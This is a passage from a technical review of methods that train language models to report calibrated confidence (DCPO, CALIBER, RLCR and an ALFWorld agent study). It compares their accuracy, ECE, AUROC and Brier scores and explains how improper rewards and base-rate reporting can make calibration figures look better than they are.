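Other mixes of users give other rewards. Tan and colleagues prove that every non-hackable reward is a weighted average of this kind, plus a fixed amount for right answers and an equal or smaller fixed amount for wrong ones.

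Wu and colleagues first put a confidence threshold t in the prompt and trained the model to decline to answer when its confidence was below t. The trained model's refusal rate barely depended on t. Training the model to state its confidence and applying the threshold afterward worked better.

### DCPO: the absolute gap

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that combining the rewards for accuracy and calibration makes the two goals interfere with each other. They prove that if a model is overconfident, and tends to be more confident when it is right, the training step that raises accuracy fastest partly opposes the step that improves calibration. Their method, DCPO, therefore uses the reward for right answers to train only the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward to train only the stated confidence. As a result, the confidence reward does not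 directly encourage wrong answers.

DCPO's confidence reward is closer to calibration error than to a proper score. It is

−|confidence − target|

where the target is λ times the share of right answers among the model's responses to the same question, plus 1 − λ times the correctness of this response (1 or 0).

With λ = 0, the target is the single outcome. Absolute error against a single outcome is improper, as shown earlier, and rewards a model for rounding its confidence to 0 or 1.

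With λ = 1, the target is the group's accuracy, so the best report is close to the question's true success rate if the group is large. But every response to the question gets the same target, so detecting an arithmetic mistake in one of them doesn't improve the model's score. The model still has to distinguish easy questions from hard ones, so this target keeps more information than the overall base rate.

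A mixture reduces both problems without removing them. With λ = 0.5 and a question the model gets right 70% of the time, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. An honest report of 0.7 has an expected gap of 0.21, while a report of 0.85 has one of 0.15, so the reward favors overconfidence.

The absolute value causes this distortion. Under squared error, the best report would be the average target, 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.7. Wang and colleagues prove that, with the same mixture, the best report under any strictly proper score is the question's true success rate.

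Their result applies to a model whose only information is how hard the question is. Suppose instead that the model detects a likely mistake in its answer and assigns that answer a 10% chance of being correct. The report that minimizes expected squared error is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4, rather than 0.1, because the group half of the target stays at 0.7.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO, with versions of DCPO that used only one half of the target, and with RLCR. Accuracy and ECE in the table are averages over five sets of mathematics problems. AUROC is for three of those sets, two of which come from the AIME, a competition for strong high school students.

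| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, MATH-500 | AUROC, AIME 2024 | AUROC, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.861 | 0.914 | 0.951 |
| DCPO, group target only | 60.5% | 0.209 | 0.874 | 0.852 | 0.836 |
| DCPO, individual target only | 58.7% | 0.138 | 0.864 | 0.831 | 0.723 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.782 | 0.823 | 0.621 |

DCPO did best on most of these measures despite its improper reward. Separating the two rewards seems to matter, because combining them raised DCPO's ECE to 0.258 and lowered its accuracy to 57.3%. The AIME figures are less certain, since each year's set has only 30 problems.

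ECE and AUROC again rank some of the methods differently. On AIME 2025, RLCR had a lower ECE than the group-only version (0.134 against 0.433), but the group-only version was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.836 against 0.621).

DCPO's lead over RLCR shrank when Wang and colleagues trained the same model with both methods and tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems. DCPO had the lower ECE, 0.122 against 0.145, so a reader who saw only ECE would choose it. But RLCR had the higher AUROC, 0.824 against 0.782, a slightly better Brier score and slightly higher accuracy. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the absolute value, because the two methods also differ in their targets and in how they apply the rewards.

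### A few favorite numbers

Even a proper reward can fail to make confidence informative if the model rarely varies the confidence it states. Wang and colleagues sampled responses from three models before any confidence training, and fewer than 5% had a confidence below 0.5. Both right and wrong answers mostly came with one of a few high values.

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence numbers a model produces. Wang and colleagues prove that the push toward a given number is proportional to how often the model already uses it. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 in 999 of 1,000 responses and 0.5 in the other. The push toward 0.5 is then about 250 times weaker than if the model used the two numbers equally often.

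When Qwen3-8B was trained with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model mostly moved between a few common confidence values, which was enough to bring its average confidence closer to its average accuracy. On one harder set of problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The final results look better than the training curve. Across the eight mathematics sets, the trained model's confidence discriminated better between correct and incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.82 after RLCR compared with 0.72 for the original model.

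Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found no gain in discrimination when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.22 and the Brier score from 0.54 to 0.25, while AUROC stayed at 0.58. The trained model was right 54.8% of the time, and reporting 0.548 for every answer would also have given a Brier score of 0.25. With Qwen3-8B, however, AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.76. RLCR's effect on discrimination therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the training setup.

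To fix this, Wang and colleagues fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning so that it uses the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 responses to each question, attach the mixed target described above as the confidence, and train on equal numbers of responses for each target value. Adding this step before RLCR lowered ECE on the mathematics sets from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863.

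Fine-tuning alone gave a less useful result on general questions. It improved calibration, lowering ECE from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612, so the model's confidence became worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

### CALIBER: confidence before and after reasoning

The choice between group accuracy and individual correctness as the target depends partly on when the model states its confidence. Before reasoning, the model can judge only the question, but afterward it can also judge its answer. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model to state its confidence at both points. It scores the first number by its squared error against the group's accuracy, and the second by its squared error against the correctness of the individual answer. A correct answer also earns one point.

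The first confidence is hard to train alongside the other rewards. Every response to a question has the same group target, so if the model states nearly the same confidence each time, the rewards hardly differ and GRPO has little to learn from. Finlay and colleagues found that the first confidence collapsed to a handful of values. They solved this by training the first confidence alone for the first part of the run.

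The table gives results for a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The "lite" methods are simplified versions that Finlay and colleagues built for a fair comparison. All the calibration rewards use squared error. In CoCA-lite, the model states its confidence only before reasoning, and the reward compares it with the group target. The last column is the Brier score the same answers would have if every confidence equaled the model's average accuracy.

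| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 0.166 | 0.139 |
| CoCA-lite | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.508 | 0.143 | 0.142 |
| RLCR | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 0.110 | 0.144 |
| DCPO-lite | 81.7% | 0.027 | 0.811 | 0.115 | 0.150 |
| CALIBER | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.115 | 0.150 |

CoCA-lite behaves almost exactly like Forecaster B. Its ECE is the second lowest, but its AUROC is close to 0.5 and its Brier score is no better than that of a constant forecast. Finlay and colleagues describe it as a near-constant predictor. Nobody set out to exploit ECE, but the model learned little beyond its average accuracy.

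CALIBER has the lowest ECE, but only by 0.001 over CoCA-lite, and RLCR has the best Brier score. The evidence for CALIBER is stronger with a 7-billion-parameter model, where it has the best Brier score, AUROC and ECE (0.028, against 0.059 for the next method). Finlay and colleagues used ECE and AUROC on these same questions to choose which saved version of each model to report, so the figures are probably a little too favorable for every method.

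They also swapped the two targets, using individual correctness for the first confidence and group accuracy for the second. On the mathematics problems, the swap made ECE slightly better for the smaller model and much worse for the larger one. On three other question sets, it made ECE worse for both.

### An agent that learns how often it fails

The gap between learning the base rate and learning to tell successes from failures is especially large when success is rare. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. Four versions of the reward used the Brier score plus a term to keep the confidences from collapsing to 0 or 1.

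| Measured over all steps | Before training | After training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.475 | 0.082–0.163 |
| ECE | 0.419 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 |

Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always reported 0.057 would have an ECE near zero, better than any trained version. Its Brier score would be 0.057 × 0.943, or 0.054, no worse than one of the trained versions and not far behind the others. Hathidara acknowledges that learning the base rate accounts for much of the improvement in both measures, and relies on other evidence for discrimination.

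The added term probably explains some of the remaining overconfidence. In one version it was 0.4c(1 − c), where c is the stated confidence. This makes the full reward improper, because it moves the best report from the true chance p to (p + 0.2)/1.4. When p is 5.7%, the best report is about 18%.

The evidence for discrimination comes mainly from the first three steps. Over whole attempts, AUROC can be high simply because failed attempts last longer, so an agent whose confidence fell steadily would score well without judging anything. In the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, compared with 0.708 for an agent that Hathidara trained only to use the right format. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

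These gains came mostly from recognizing which tasks were hard. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, none of the four versions met the preset standard for improvement. In TextWorld, another text-based environment, training did improve the ability to tell such attempts apart in the early steps.

Hathidara also compared proper and improper rewards by training on recorded attempts at WebShop, a simulated online store. AUROC was 0.882 with the spherical score, 0.864 with the Brier score and 0.828 with log loss, which are all proper, and 0.839 with absolute error, which is improper. The 95% intervals overlap. Training without a confidence reward gave an AUROC of 0.559.

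In this comparison, having some confidence reward mattered more for ranking than which one was used. The rewards may still differ in how good their probabilities are, because AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. Part of every result may also come from the position of the step, since a predictor that used only the step number and output length reached an AUROC of 0.799.

### What published results include

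Most of these studies report accuracy, ECE, AUROC and the Brier score, so a reader can detect a constant forecaster by comparing the Brier score with a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy. Ma and colleagues, however, report ECE, AUROC and a version of ECE that counts only overconfidence, but no proper score, so a reader can't tell how much DCPO's improper reward distorted its probabilities.

Papers more often use calibration error for their headline figures. Finlay and colleagues lead with a 52.5% reduction in ECE on the mathematics problems, from a comparison between CALIBER and DCPO-lite with the smaller model. In the same comparison, the Brier score improved by only 4%, from 0.136 to 0.130.

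Wu and colleagues report that their 4-billion-parameter model has a calibration error on SimpleQA similar to those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it answers far fewer of these factual questions correctly. A small model could also match those two models' calibration error by stating its own low success rate as its confidence in every answer.

Wu and colleagues' other main measure is harder for a constant forecaster to exploit. It measures how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves, on a logarithmic scale, when users reject answers below their own confidence thresholds instead of accepting every answer. In the running example, A's improvement is 0.29 and B's is zero, because users accept either all of B's answers or none, whatever their threshold. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, Wu and colleagues' model scored 0.806 and GPT-5 scored 0.207.

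Comparing methods only with one another can also hide how poorly they all perform. On SimpleQA, the smaller CALIBER model had the best Brier score of the seven versions that Finlay and colleagues tested, 0.163, against 0.687 for the standard reward. The model was right on 5% of the questions, so always reporting a confidence of 0.05 would have earned a better score, about 0.048.
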